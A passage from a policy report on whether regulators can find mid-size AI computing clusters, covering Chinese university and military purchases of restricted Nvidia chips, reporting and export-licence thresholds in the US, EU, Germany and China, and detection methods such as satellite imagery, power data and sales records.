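Harvard's recent expansion of its Kempner cluster was much larger than the Xi'an purchase but left less of a public record. John lists the 616 new GPUs by model but gives no price, supplier or contract. At $43,900 each, the 424 H200s alone would have cost about $19 million, roughly 150 times as much as the two cards in Xi'an. The announcement comes from Cambridge, but the cluster is in a shared data centre in western Massachusetts, so an inspector who relied on the buyer's address would go to the wrong place.

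Public funding makes a cluster only partly visible. The NSF paid for UT Austin's Horizon, so its existence was never in doubt, but the computing centre itself reported how many of its GPUs had been installed and when.

### What investigators found in Chinese tenders

The United States has restricted exports of its best AI chips to China since October 2022, which makes any later Chinese university tender that names an A100 newsworthy. Reporters have read Chinese tenders more closely than anyone seems to have read American or European ones. Reuters' *China's military and government buy Nvidia chips despite US ban* (2024) described small batches going to military bodies, state research institutes and universities. For a New York Times investigation, the research group C4ADS reviewed more than 100,000 procurement documents and also found large universities among the buyers.

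*China's Procurement of Restricted NVIDIA AI Chips* (Burgiss, 2025) gives several examples from 2024. A research institute in Guangdong bought ten H100s in April, and Tsinghua University announced awards for H100s in June and H800s in July. The H800 contract called for delivery within ten working days, which suggests the supplier had the cards or knew where to get them.

The purchases continued in 2025 and 2026. WireScreen's *Deep Learning* (2026) analysed 54 Tsinghua records and found awards for A100s, H100s and the newer RTX 5090 between November 2025 and May 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese universities performing military research acquired Super Micro servers* reports on two purchases that Reuters found at Harbin Institute of Technology and Beihang University. Baptista found several more, and a longer version of his story, *Chinese university bought chips despite U.S. blacklist* (2026),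 adds another at Beihang.

| University | Date | Chips | Price (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harbin Institute of Technology | July 2025 | 8 A100 | not reported |
| Beihang | March 2026 | 4 A100 | not reported |
| Beihang | April 2026 | 4 A800 | 489,000 |
| Wuhan University of Technology | June 2026 | 1 H100, in a server | 355,000 |
| Wuhan University of Technology | 2026 | 4 A100 | 344,000 |
| Shenzhen University | September 2026 | 3 H100 | 769,800 |
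| Northwestern Polytechnical | October 2026 | 2 H200 | 874,700 |

These seven purchases total 26 chips, or about 12 H100-equivalents. Even combined, they would be smaller than the smallest mid-size cluster. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) covers more institutions but has a similar result. It found at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, in university and institute contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026.

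Larger orders turn up in military records. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, mention a People's Liberation Army laboratory that requested sixteen H100s in May 2025. WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) covers more than 3,800 military and government records from 2019 to 2025. The largest contract, for about $55 million, was for a cluster of 474 servers at the National University of Defense Technology, which is clearly mid-size by price. The money would buy about 1,250 H100s at $43,900 each, but WireScreen's summary doesn't give the number of GPUs, and some of the servers may have none.

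The records are too incomplete to show that the Chinese military sought few chips. Only about 540 of WireScreen's 3,800 records, or 14%, name a specific chip model. C4ADS (2026) likewise counted only chips that the available documents mention explicitly, and considers its totals almost certainly too low. These gaps weaken Nvidia's argument that the quantities are reassuringly small. Its spokesman John Rizzo told The New York Times, for *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026), that advanced AI systems typically use 100,000 chips or more, far more than the Chinese military had requested in WireScreen's records.

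### Was anything delivered?

Some advertised purchases never happen. Zhejiang Lab, a Chinese research institute, said in a tender that it intended to spend 184,000 yuan on Amazon's cloud services, but a spokesperson later said it hadn't made the purchase, according to ThePrint. Reuters' *Chinese universities with military links bought Super Micro servers* (2026) mentions two more universities that sought similar servers, but it is unclear whether they bought them. Adding up tenders can also count the same chips twice, because buyers may readvertise a failed request. The New York Times reports that the Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, a military research body, had to do this with some of its requests, in another form.

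An award notice is much better evidence of a purchase than a tender is. Baptista points out that Chinese law requires public purchasers to check that a supplier can fulfil an order before they announce the winner. Investigators don't always distinguish the two kinds of record. C4ADS writes that institutions "procured" the 56 chips, but one of its four published examples, for two A800s and ten gaming cards at Shanghai Maritime University, is a tender that the university had not yet awarded. C4ADS doesn't say whether its total includes the hardware in that tender.

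WireScreen's author, John Costello, told The New York Times that his data showed "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping the Chinese military. The newspaper and The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* both note that the records document suppliers' agreements to deliver, not the deliveries. Costello is very probably right that many of the chips arrived, since buyers would hardly have kept placing such orders for six years if suppliers never filled them. But nobody can work out from these awards how many chips were installed.

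A supplier's name is even weaker evidence of what a buyer received. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* found that at least 23 Chinese companies that Nvidia lists as partners had won bids from blacklisted buyers, but the records didn't show that every deal included Nvidia products.

### Have Chinese buyers started to hide their purchases?

They have reasons to, since a published tender can draw attention from American sanctions officials and, since November 2025, embarrass the buyer at home. That month Beijing ordered state-funded data centres to stop buying or using foreign AI chips, according to FDD's *Signaling Confidence in Its Domestic Industry, China Bans Foreign AI Chips* (2025).

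There is some evidence that buyers disguise orders for Nvidia chips. WireScreen found that military units often tried to buy them inside servers from approved Chinese brands, so that the order looked domestic. Live in the Future's *Chinese Universities Ordered 'Domestic' AI Chips. The Specs Only Match Nvidia's H200* summarises a Jamestown Foundation study of tenders from late 2025. In some of them, universities asked for "domestic chips" with 141 gigabytes of memory, the same as an H200. This second-hand account is somewhat muddled, because it lists Jilin University both among buyers who used the "domestic" label and among those who openly named the H200. If the pattern is real, a search for Nvidia model names would miss these tenders, but a search for "141 GB" would find them.

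Evidence that universities have stopped publishing purchase notices is much harder to find. In November 2026, CNN reported that at least six blacklisted universities had disclosed purchases of restricted chips, two of them within the previous few months (quoted in Political Wire's *Blacklisted Chinese Universities Procured Nvidia Chips* (2026)). So publication had not ended by then. It may have become less common, but outsiders can't tell because they have no list of purchases to check the notices against.

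### Purchases that leave a poor record

Rented computing is probably the largest gap in these records, at least in China. In January 2026, Northwestern Polytechnical's cybersecurity school signed two contracts, each for seven months' access to a server with eight H200s. One contract cost 441,700 yuan, almost the same as the management school later paid for a single H200 card. Over the year, the university rented access to at least 32 Nvidia chips and is known to have bought two. A regulator could learn from the records that the university had used the rented chips, but Baptista found little information in them about where the servers were, which a regulator would need to know to inspect them.

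Some rental contracts don't identify a machine. Burgiss describes a 24-month agreement at Huazhong University of Science and Technology for 43 "unit months" of H800 time. That averages fewer than two units at once, but a unit could be one GPU or a server with eight.

Framework contracts can also hide individual purchases. A purchasing organisation negotiates prices once, and its members then place orders without a new tender. NASPO ValuePoint does this for public bodies in many American states. The public can read the framework contract, which sets out suppliers and discounts, but the order for a particular cluster may exist only in the university's own files.

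The public notice for a large mixed order may not identify the GPUs. One of C4ADS's examples, for a medical AI platform at Peking University, is a single lot containing an Nvidia network switch, Dell storage and a type of Huawei server designed to hold GPUs, but C4ADS's listing gives no GPU model. Donated hardware may have no tender, and when several laboratories buy nodes for a shared cluster, each order can be too small to require a public notice.

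Even a complete set of purchase records would increasingly overstate how many chips universities have, because award notices don't record when they sell old servers, scrap them or strip them for parts. High-Flyer, for instance, retired its first large cluster after 18 months, but a running total of its purchases would still include those 1,100 GPUs.

### Would the authorities have the data?

MIRI's draft agreement relies on sales records from chip and server companies to check what owners declare. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* adds, without giving a reason, that data on academic purchases "will also be readily available to the domestic authorities".

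The claim is about half right for American equipment bought with federal grants. The records should exist, with serial numbers and locations, and federal agencies have a right of access to records connected with their own grants. But each university keeps its own register in its own format. The government would need at least one reply from each of the 187 R1 universities, and many replies would list servers but not which GPUs they contain. Some entries would probably be missing altogether, because GPUs can be booked as consumables, as South Korean auditors found.

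The government has weaker access when a university pays with gifts, endowment income or tuition fees. No federal agency then has a grant file to start from, so officials would need some other legal power to demand the information. The draft agreement would create one by making owners report their clusters, but the authorities would then be relying on the same declarations that the purchase data is supposed to check.

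The claim is more plausible for China, where the state runs most leading universities and officials can presumably see contracts that the public can't. Even there, Baptista found that the awards went to several little-known suppliers and that the records contained little information about where the chips came from.

MIRI's ratings are more cautious than its sentence about universities. It rates supply chain tracking as very useful to domestic authorities for finding clusters of 1,000 H100-equivalents or more, but says it "can't be relied on" at 100 or 16. Most university clusters are probably in those lower ranges. MIRI's timetable allows 100 days to register clusters above 100 H100-equivalents and two years for the rest.

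Procurement and grant records are better described as "obtainable" than "readily available". A purchasing office could probably find a $4.4 million order for 100 H100s within days. But if five laboratories had bought a total of sixteen H100s over three years, partly with gift money, finding them all could require an audit.

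## Which clusters must be reported under existing law?

A law requiring owners to report their clusters would spare a regulator much of the search through purchase records. As of December 2026, no American federal law requires a university or company to report a cluster because of its size. The rules in force are triggered instead by the computation used to train a model, the power a data centre can draw, or the export of a chip. Some of these rules cover mid-size clusters, almost all outside the United States, but none produces a list of research clusters and their chips.

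### Laws about models

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. A company that trains one with more than 10²⁵ FLOP must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level, or of learning that it will. It must also document how much computation and time the training took, and provide this on request. The Act doesn't require an inventory of hardware.

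The Act has a broad exemption for research, which covers models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, as well as research and testing before a model goes on the market. A university could lose the exemption by releasing a model for anyone to use, since even free distribution can count as placing it on the market. But a laboratory that kept its model to itself could train for a year without having to report anything to the Commission.

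American state laws set a higher threshold. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to publish information about their models and report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, exempts accredited colleges and universities that are doing academic research. The exemption makes little practical difference at present. At the optimistic speeds used earlier, 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 3,200 H100s a year, and only UT Austin's Horizon is that large among the American university machines described so far.

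The federal government's newest policy, a White House executive order of 2 June 2026 called *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, contains nothing about clusters. It tells the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their hacking ability rather than on computation. Developers may then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill in Congress from Sanders and Casar, would go much further by creating a new federal agency and pausing advanced AI development. Their summary of the bill gives no size of cluster or training run at which the duties would begin.

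### The American proposal to register clusters

The United States came closest to a register of clusters under President Biden. His executive order of October 2023 directed the Commerce Department to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report it, including its location and total computing power. In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a rule to carry this out (Federal Register, 2024). The proposal covered clusters with both a theoretical speed above 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training and links between machines faster than 300 gigabits per second.

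BIS excluded the sparsity shortcut from the speed but didn't specify a numerical precision, so the threshold in chips depends on which of the H100's ratings one uses:

- at 16 bits: 10²⁰ ÷ (990 × 10¹²) ≈ 101,000 H100s
- at 8 bits: 10²⁰ ÷ (1,979 × 10¹²) ≈ 50,500 H100s

That is 10 to 20 times the upper limit of the mid-size range. By the earlier estimates, the hardware would cost between $2.2 billion and $4.4 billion and need 73 to 146 MW. Horizon would reach a tenth of the threshold at 16 bits and a fifth at 8. Its Blackwell chips can also work at 4 bits, about four times as fast as at 16, which would bring it to two-fifths. If BIS had kept the threshold unchanged, each move to lower precision would have reduced the number of chips needed to reach it.

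The condition on link speed would have excluded some clusters regardless of their computing power. Stanford's Marlowe meets it, but the National Research Platform's A10 servers don't. The owner of a cluster with links of 200 gigabits per second, half as fast as Marlowe's, would not have had to report it even if it had 200,000 chips.

BIS did not exempt universities. It defined "company" to include non-commercial organisations and wrote that the term may encompass "academic institutions" and "research centers". Universities fell outside the reporting requirement only because their machines were too small. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology firms.

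Anyone above the thresholds would have had to email BIS every quarter about their plans for the next six months, then answer its questions within 30 days. An owner with nothing new to declare would have had to confirm that for seven quarters before it could stop. The required topics all concerned AI models: training plans, security, who held the finished model and its safety test results. BIS could have added questions about chip models or serial numbers, but the proposal didn't require any.

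The 2023 order's threshold for biological models would have mattered much more to research clusters than its general one. It set the reporting threshold at 10²³ FLOP, a thousandth of the general figure, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA or proteins. BIS planned to cover these models in a separate survey. A hundred H100s can reach 10²³ FLOP in about 12 days. The cell model that Stanford announced for September 2026, using 192 of Marlowe's GPUs for a week, would take about 6 × 10²² FLOP at 16 bits and 50% utilisation, or 1.1 × 10²³ at 8 bits. If a model like that used mostly sequence data, a university might have had to report a week-long training run on a mid-size cluster.

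### What became of the proposal

BIS took comments on the proposed rule until 11 October 2024. In November, AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, listed the rule as not finalised in its entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). President Trump revoked the requirement on which the rule was based on 20 January 2025, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026).

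The proposal was nevertheless still on the department's agenda in September 2025, listed under "final rule stage", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025). This probably reflects slow updating of the agenda more than any plan to issue the rule. The Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* for fiscal 2026 names three important BIS actions, on AI chip exports, copper tariffs and drones. *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, a summary of the department's latest agenda by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, doesn't mention cluster reporting among the pending or withdrawn rules, but it concentrates on international trade and may have left it out. There is no sign that BIS ever finalised the rule, so nobody has to comply with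 it. It is unclear whether BIS has formally withdrawn it.

The government may still have the power to ask about clusters. BIS based its proposal on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information and inspect records and premises to study whether American industry can support national defence. On 26 January 2024 BIS used this power to send a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing large models. The Department of Commerce still lists industrial base surveys among the functions of BIS's regulations. BIS could therefore probably send a questionnaire to every R1 university, provided it could show a link to national defence and Congress kept renewing the Act.

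Regulatory visibility includes records that an authority can lawfully demand. On a generous reading of that definition, most American research clusters are already visible to regulators, although no federal agency has a list of them. A survey would not make them more visible to the public, because the Act generally requires the government to keep the answers confidential.

### Laws about a building's power

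Europe's energy rules reach much smaller machines. The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 requires annual reports from data centres whose installed computing equipment has a power demand of at least 500 kW. At the earlier figure of 1.27 kW per H100, before cooling, that is about 390 H100s. The equivalent differs for other generations of chip:

| Chip | Power per GPU, with its share of the server | GPUs at 500 kW | H100-equivalents |
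|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 0.81 kW | 620 | 190 |
| H100 | 1.27 kW | 390 | 390 |
| B200 | 1.79 kW | 280 | 640 |

The directive exempts data centres used exclusively for defence and civil protection, but has no exemption for universities or public laboratories. Operators report either to a national authority or directly to a European database. They must give the data centre's name, owner, location, floor area, installed power, energy and water use, and a measure of server capacity, but they don't have to list GPU models or numbers.

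The Commission estimated that only about a third of the data centres required to report in the first round, in 2024, did so. A regulator who treated the first database as complete would therefore have missed most of the facilities it was meant to cover, though a later round may have gone better. It is unclear whether universities did better or worse than companies. A campus machine room has no commercial operator with a compliance department, and the university's computing office may not know that an energy law applies to it.

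Germany's Energy Efficiency Act of 2023 set a lower threshold than the EU's, creating a national register for data centres with a connected load of at least 300 kW. That is about 240 H100s if the load covers only computing equipment, or about 200 if it includes cooling. The Act covers publicly owned data centres, and some of its energy management duties apply to them at a smaller size than to private ones. A copy of Marlowe in Germany would need about 316 kW for its computing equipment, so it would have to register under the Act but would fall below the EU's threshold. The lower limit may not last, because Germany's governing parties agreed in 2025 to cut the Act back to what EU law requires. It is also uncertain what share of the data centres required to register have done so, because Germany has no official list of all data centres above 300 kW to compare the register with.

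Even a perfect energy report describes a whole building, which may hold several clusters or none of interest. A university data centre could exceed the 500 kW reporting threshold with email servers, storage and conventional processors, without having any GPUs. A university with 600 H100s split equally between two sites could stay below the threshold at both. In a commercial data centre, the operator files the report, so a laboratory that rents space there may not be named. The public sees less than the authorities do. The directive requires operators to publish much of the information themselves, except for trade secrets, but the European database shows only totals.

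The United States has no federal register of this kind. The Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics agency, has run pilot surveys of data centres and samples commercial buildings to estimate national energy use. The sample leaves out most buildings, and confidentiality law restricts many of the agency's survey answers to statistical purposes, so another regulator couldn't simply use them to look up an owner.

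### What export licences reveal about foreign clusters

When a chip needs an American export licence, the application normally names the buyer, the end user, the chip model and the quantity, which is close to what a register of clusters would record. The seller supplies this information, so the owner doesn't have to volunteer it. For many destinations, even one eight-GPU server requires a licence.

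The list of countries to which advanced chip exports need a licence changed again in November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files certain reports. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule also restored earlier licence requirements for several groups of countries that the United States considers risky. Saudi Arabia is in one of those groups, so the US government should have a record of the 2,800 GH200s at KAUST.

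Universities in close allies such as Britain, Germany and Australia can generally buy H100s without a licence, but a Chinese company's laboratory in those countries needs one because the requirement depends on where the company is headquartered. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) describes guidance from May that confirmed this for any entity with a parent company in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country, wherever the chips are going.

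Domestic sales need no licence, so the American government may have no record of 500 H100s bought by a university in California, even though it will now have a record of the chips and their owner when a university in Singapore buys 16.

American officials have twice come close to a much wider system. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences worldwide. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains that 18 allies would have faced almost no restrictions, while most other countries would have had caps on chips. Companies could have raised those caps by meeting security standards and accepting strict reporting rules. BIS announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule and formally rescinded it in the November 2026 regulation.

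The second attempt was a draft rule that would have required American approval for AI chip exports to any country, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). BIS sent it for White House review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March, as Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reported. An administration official called the discussions preliminary. If the rule had taken effect without an exception for small orders, the United States would have had a record of new American-designed AI chips at almost every foreign university, but still no such record for American universities.

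The November rule also covers rented computing for the first time. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips abroad that it couldn't have bought. A licence is now necessary if the exporter knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of computing to companies headquartered in China or the other listed countries. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits:

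- one H100: 990 × 16 ≈ 15,800
- threshold: 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

This is well inside the mid-size range, and about a hundredth of the speed in the 2024 proposal. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS counts data centres together if they are networked to share work as one system, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting such a service between buildings. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence. Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt. Small rentals also remain below the threshold. The eight-H200 servers that Northwestern Polytechnical University rented in January 2026 would each reach about 1% of it, even if they were outside China.

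Licence files record what the government approved for shipment, so they need checking against what arrived and where it is now. They also leave out smuggled chips, which a regulator would most want to find. Since January, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, officials have considered applications to sell H200s and weaker chips to China case by case instead of presuming refusal. Each legal sale is on file in Washington, but the only record of the two H200 cards in Xi'an may well be a notice on the university's website.

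### What the Chinese government can see

China regulates AI services and data centres separately. Companies that offer generative AI to the public must register with the internet regulator, but the rules exclude research institutes and companies that don't offer such a service. As in Europe, the registration covers the model rather than the computing cluster.

The authorities probably learn more from construction approval. China requires an energy review for new investment projects above a threshold that has long been 5 million kWh of electricity a year. That averages about 570 kW, enough to run roughly 390 H100s at full load with the building's overhead included, which happens to match the EU's figure. However, a university that adds servers to an existing machine room may not need a review, and an approved plan doesn't show which chips were eventually installed.

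China's central government can also learn about clusters in less formal ways. Reuters reported in 2025 that the country's planning agency was assessing data centres nationwide after a building boom had left many underused. The government can order state universities to answer its questions. It has ordered state-funded data centres to stop using foreign AI chips, which gives it a reason to ask which chips they have, but also gives a laboratory with Nvidia cards a reason not to report them. There is no known public register of Chinese clusters by size, and outsiders have little basis for judging how complete the government's information is.

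### The thresholds compared

The table converts each threshold to H100-equivalents, assuming all chips are H100s. Laws about models have no hardware threshold, so the table gives the number of H100s that could reach their compute limits in a year at the optimistic speeds used earlier. The draft treaty has no legal force, but its limit of 16 H100-equivalents is lower than all of these thresholds except those for export licences.

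| Rule | Trigger | H100-equivalents | Mid-size bands reached | In force, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US cluster proposal (2024) | 10²⁰ operations per second | 50,000–100,000 | None | No |
| California SB 53 | Training above 10²⁶ FLOP | 3,200 for a year | Part of 1,000–5,000, if used for such a model | Yes |
| EU AI Act | Training above 10²⁵ FLOP | 320 for a year | Part of 100–1,000 and all of 1,000–5,000, if used for such a model; research exempt | Yes |
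| US remote-access rule | 12,000,000 TPP | 760 | Part of 100–1,000 and all of 1,000–5,000, only abroad and for listed countries' companies | Yes |
| EU energy reporting | 500 kW of computing equipment | 390 | Part of 100–1,000 and all of 1,000–5,000, if in one data centre | Yes |
| Chinese energy review | 5 million kWh a year | 390 | Part of 100–1,000 and all of 1,000–5,000, new projects only | Yes |
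| German energy register | 300 kW connected load | 200–240 | Part of 100–1,000 and all of 1,000–5,000, if in one data centre | Yes, under the 2023 Act |
| US export licences | Export of an advanced chip to a listed country or company | 1 | All three, only abroad | Yes |

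## How small a cluster can be found without its owner's help?

No law in force gives regulators a list of research clusters, so an authority that wanted one might have to look for the machines itself. From outside a building, it could probably find clusters that draw more than about 10 MW, which is more than any mid-size cluster draws. Sales records and interviews can reveal much smaller machines, but nobody seems to have measured how small a machine can be and still be found this way.

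### What satellites can see

Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory in satellite images: cooling units on or around the building, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation. The cooling units are the most informative, because nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat that the building must remove. Epoch AI counts the fans, measures them and compares them with the specifications of hundreds of products to estimate the power of the computers inside. It expects to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80% of the time. Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors, as when Epoch AI mistook a Microsoft site's air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size.

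Finding a site is harder than measuring one. Epoch AI usually starts from a news report, a company announcement or an existing database and then looks for the building, although it found some Amazon and Microsoft sites by chance while searching for one of Meta's. It records these sites in a database separate from its dataset of GPU clusters. On 3 December 2026 it estimated that the site database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. It says it may be missing many sites below 100 MW, and a cluster of 5,000 H100s needs only about 7.3 MW.

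Satellites can also photograph heat. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) suggests that a working data centre may stand out because its temperature hardly changes during the day. SatVu (2025), a company that sells thermal images from space, published an image of a bitcoin mine in Texas at a resolution of 3.5 metres. But that site is among the largest data centres in the United States. A cluster of 32 servers might take up 30 square metres, or two or three pixels, and the image would show the roof above it.

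### How the signs fade

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) worked out what remains of these signs in smaller clusters, mostly from manufacturers' designs and American building surveys.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling equipment | Where else it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly on very large buildings |
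| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on the roof or the ground | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, offices |
| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary packaged air conditioning | 43% of American commercial buildings |

A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so an array of cooling towers beside a building that small is a strong clue. A cluster of 100 H100-equivalents fits into a 12-metre shipping container and needs no outdoor equipment that an ordinary office wouldn't have. Drones and aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites, but they also show only the exterior.

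In at least one empirical test, Joshua Clymer built a program in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW). Clymer's notes describe the smallest as a small university cluster. At the earlier figure of 1.45 kW per H100, 0.5 MW would run about 340 H100s.

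Four misses are weak evidence that small sites can't be found, because a program that could find half of them would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten also acknowledge that more effort, or an intelligence agency's equipment, might reveal smaller sites.

The amount of computing that fits below 10 MW also grows as chips become more efficient. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 MW with 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 1 kW each. With the overheads used earlier, 10 MW would power about 6,900 H100s, or enough of the newer B200s to match 11,000 H100s. Even UT Austin's Horizon, which is too large to count as mid-size here, would need only about 8 MW if its GPUs drew as much power as B200s.

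### A 256-GPU cluster on a campus

A cluster of 256 H100s, one server more than Stanford's Marlowe, would draw about 370 kW at full load. Koopmanschap and Barten list large university campuses among the ordinary customers that can draw about 10 MW continuously. The cluster would account for 3.7% of a 10 MW campus load. A utility that metered only the whole campus couldn't distinguish the cluster's load from that of a new laboratory building or extra air conditioning in hot weather.

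Ordinary laboratory equipment can together use as much power as the cluster. A freezer that keeps biological samples at −80 °C uses very roughly 20 kWh a day, so about 450 of them would match it. Because freezers also run day and night, a steady load, the usual sign of a data centre, wouldn't distinguish the cluster from them.

Heat is no easier to trace. Many large campuses cool their buildings with chilled water from a central plant, which would release the cluster's heat along with heat from the other buildings. A thermal image would therefore lead an investigator to the plant rather than to the building that houses the cluster.

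Readings from inside the campus would be far more useful. If a building normally drew 500 kW, its meter reading would rise by more than half when the cluster was busy. But the university owns that meter, so a regulator would need the university's cooperation or a legal power to demand the data.

### MIRI's ratings

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* rates eleven methods by the size of cluster they could help to find. It does this once for governments searching their own territory and again for countries checking on each other. These are the domestic ratings, with a dash where MIRI left the cell blank:

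| Method | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory reporting | very useful | very useful | very useful | very useful | very useful |
| Supply chain tracking | very useful | very useful | very useful | somewhat | somewhat |
| Inspections | very useful | very useful | very useful | very useful | somewhat |
| Storage and compensation for owners | – | – | somewhat | very useful | very useful |
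| Satellites and aircraft | very useful | very useful | somewhat | – | – |
| Power monitoring | somewhat | somewhat | – | – | – |
| Human intelligence and interviews | very useful | very useful | very useful | very useful | somewhat |
| Tracking through chip firmware | – | – | – | somewhat | somewhat |
| Sting operations | – | – | – | very useful | very useful |
| Black market monitoring | – | – | somewhat | very useful | very useful |
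| Whistleblowers | somewhat | somewhat | somewhat | somewhat | somewhat |

Mandatory reporting, compensation and firmware tracking all depend on the owner's cooperation. The blanks seem to mean either that a method can't find a cluster of that size or that it isn't needed. For example, satellites can't pick out 16 chips, and finding 100,000 doesn't require an undercover chip sale.

For international checks, MIRI rates whistleblowers and supply chain tracking as very useful at all five sizes, and power monitoring as very useful at 10,000 and above. Interviews drop to somewhat useful at all sizes. Some of these ratings look odd, because foreign inspectors might see only samples of the sales records that domestic authorities hold in full. The ratings probably reflect how much a method adds to the others available, so they are a weak guide to the chance that it would find a given cluster.

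The draft agreement's notes describe clusters of 100,000 chips as easy to find and clusters of 10,000 as probably fairly easy. They say it is unclear how easy clusters of 1,000 are to find, and that below 100 chips the search "may start to become quite difficult", though these are judgements rather than measurements.

Koopmanschap and Barten agree with MIRI about a cluster size of 10,000 but are more pessimistic about smaller clusters. MIRI rates satellites as somewhat useful at 1,000, but Koopmanschap and Barten think a data centre's chiller looks much like a hotel's at that size. They also doubt that electricity data can identify an AI site at 10 MW, because many other customers use as much. Scher and Thiergart think satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other data centres. These works did not reach their shared conclusions fully independently, because Scher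 is also an author of MIRI's draft, and Koopmanschap and Barten build on its framework.

### Suppliers, inspectors and staff

MIRI's draft would rely on several years of sales records from chip makers such as Nvidia and Huawei and server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that data centres also contain many other specialised components, whose suppliers may know about a site. Information from sellers is much more promising than a power reading for finding the 256-GPU cluster. The cluster's power use may not stand out from the rest of the campus's, but its hardware would cost about $11 million, and whoever sold it should have a record of the buyer.

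Knowing who bought AI chips isn't always enough to find them. Koopmanschap and Barten, using Epoch AI's data, report that researchers could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the company that owned them. Another 1.1 million were somewhere in China, and about 3.4 million belonged to a mix of smaller known owners and unknown ones. Even the earlier high estimate for American research universities, 123,000 GPUs, is less than 4% of that last group. National sales totals are therefore too coarse to show whether a list of university clusters is complete, so a regulator would need the individual orders.

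Regulators can't trace resold chips through the manufacturer's sales records. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. MIRI estimates 100,000 to 1 million H100s. The manufacturer's records for those chips would probably list a buyer who no longer has them.

Inspections can settle whether a cluster exists, since anyone who walks into a large machine room can see what it is, but somebody first has to choose which room to inspect. If one of a campus's 150 buildings held the cluster, an inspector who visited ten at random would find it about 7% of the time. An invoice, a meter reading or a tip makes the visit much more worthwhile. For suspected sites abroad, MIRI proposes "challenge inspections" by the United States and China.

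Interviews are a likely source of leads. Installing 32 servers involves sales staff, electricians, cooling technicians and the people who will run the cluster, and any of them could tell an investigator which building it went into. Installing two servers, with sixteen H100s and a load of about 23 kW, involves far fewer people, which may be why MIRI rates interviews lower at that size.

Whistleblowers have to believe that something is wrong and come forward on their own. The draft agreement would offer them legal protection and asylum, mainly so that they will expose secret state projects. A graduate student who uses an unregistered cluster probably doesn't know that it should be registered, so a regulator would learn more by asking the student than by waiting for the student to come forward.

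### Universities and closed company sites

Koopmanschap and Barten expect smaller facilities to leave fewer traces because they employ fewer people and have a lower public profile. This reasoning applies better to a company's machine room than to a shared university cluster, which can have many users. At the Australian ratio of nearly three users per GPU, a 256-GPU cluster would have about 700 users, though this estimate would be too high if some of the Australian users used only conventional processors.

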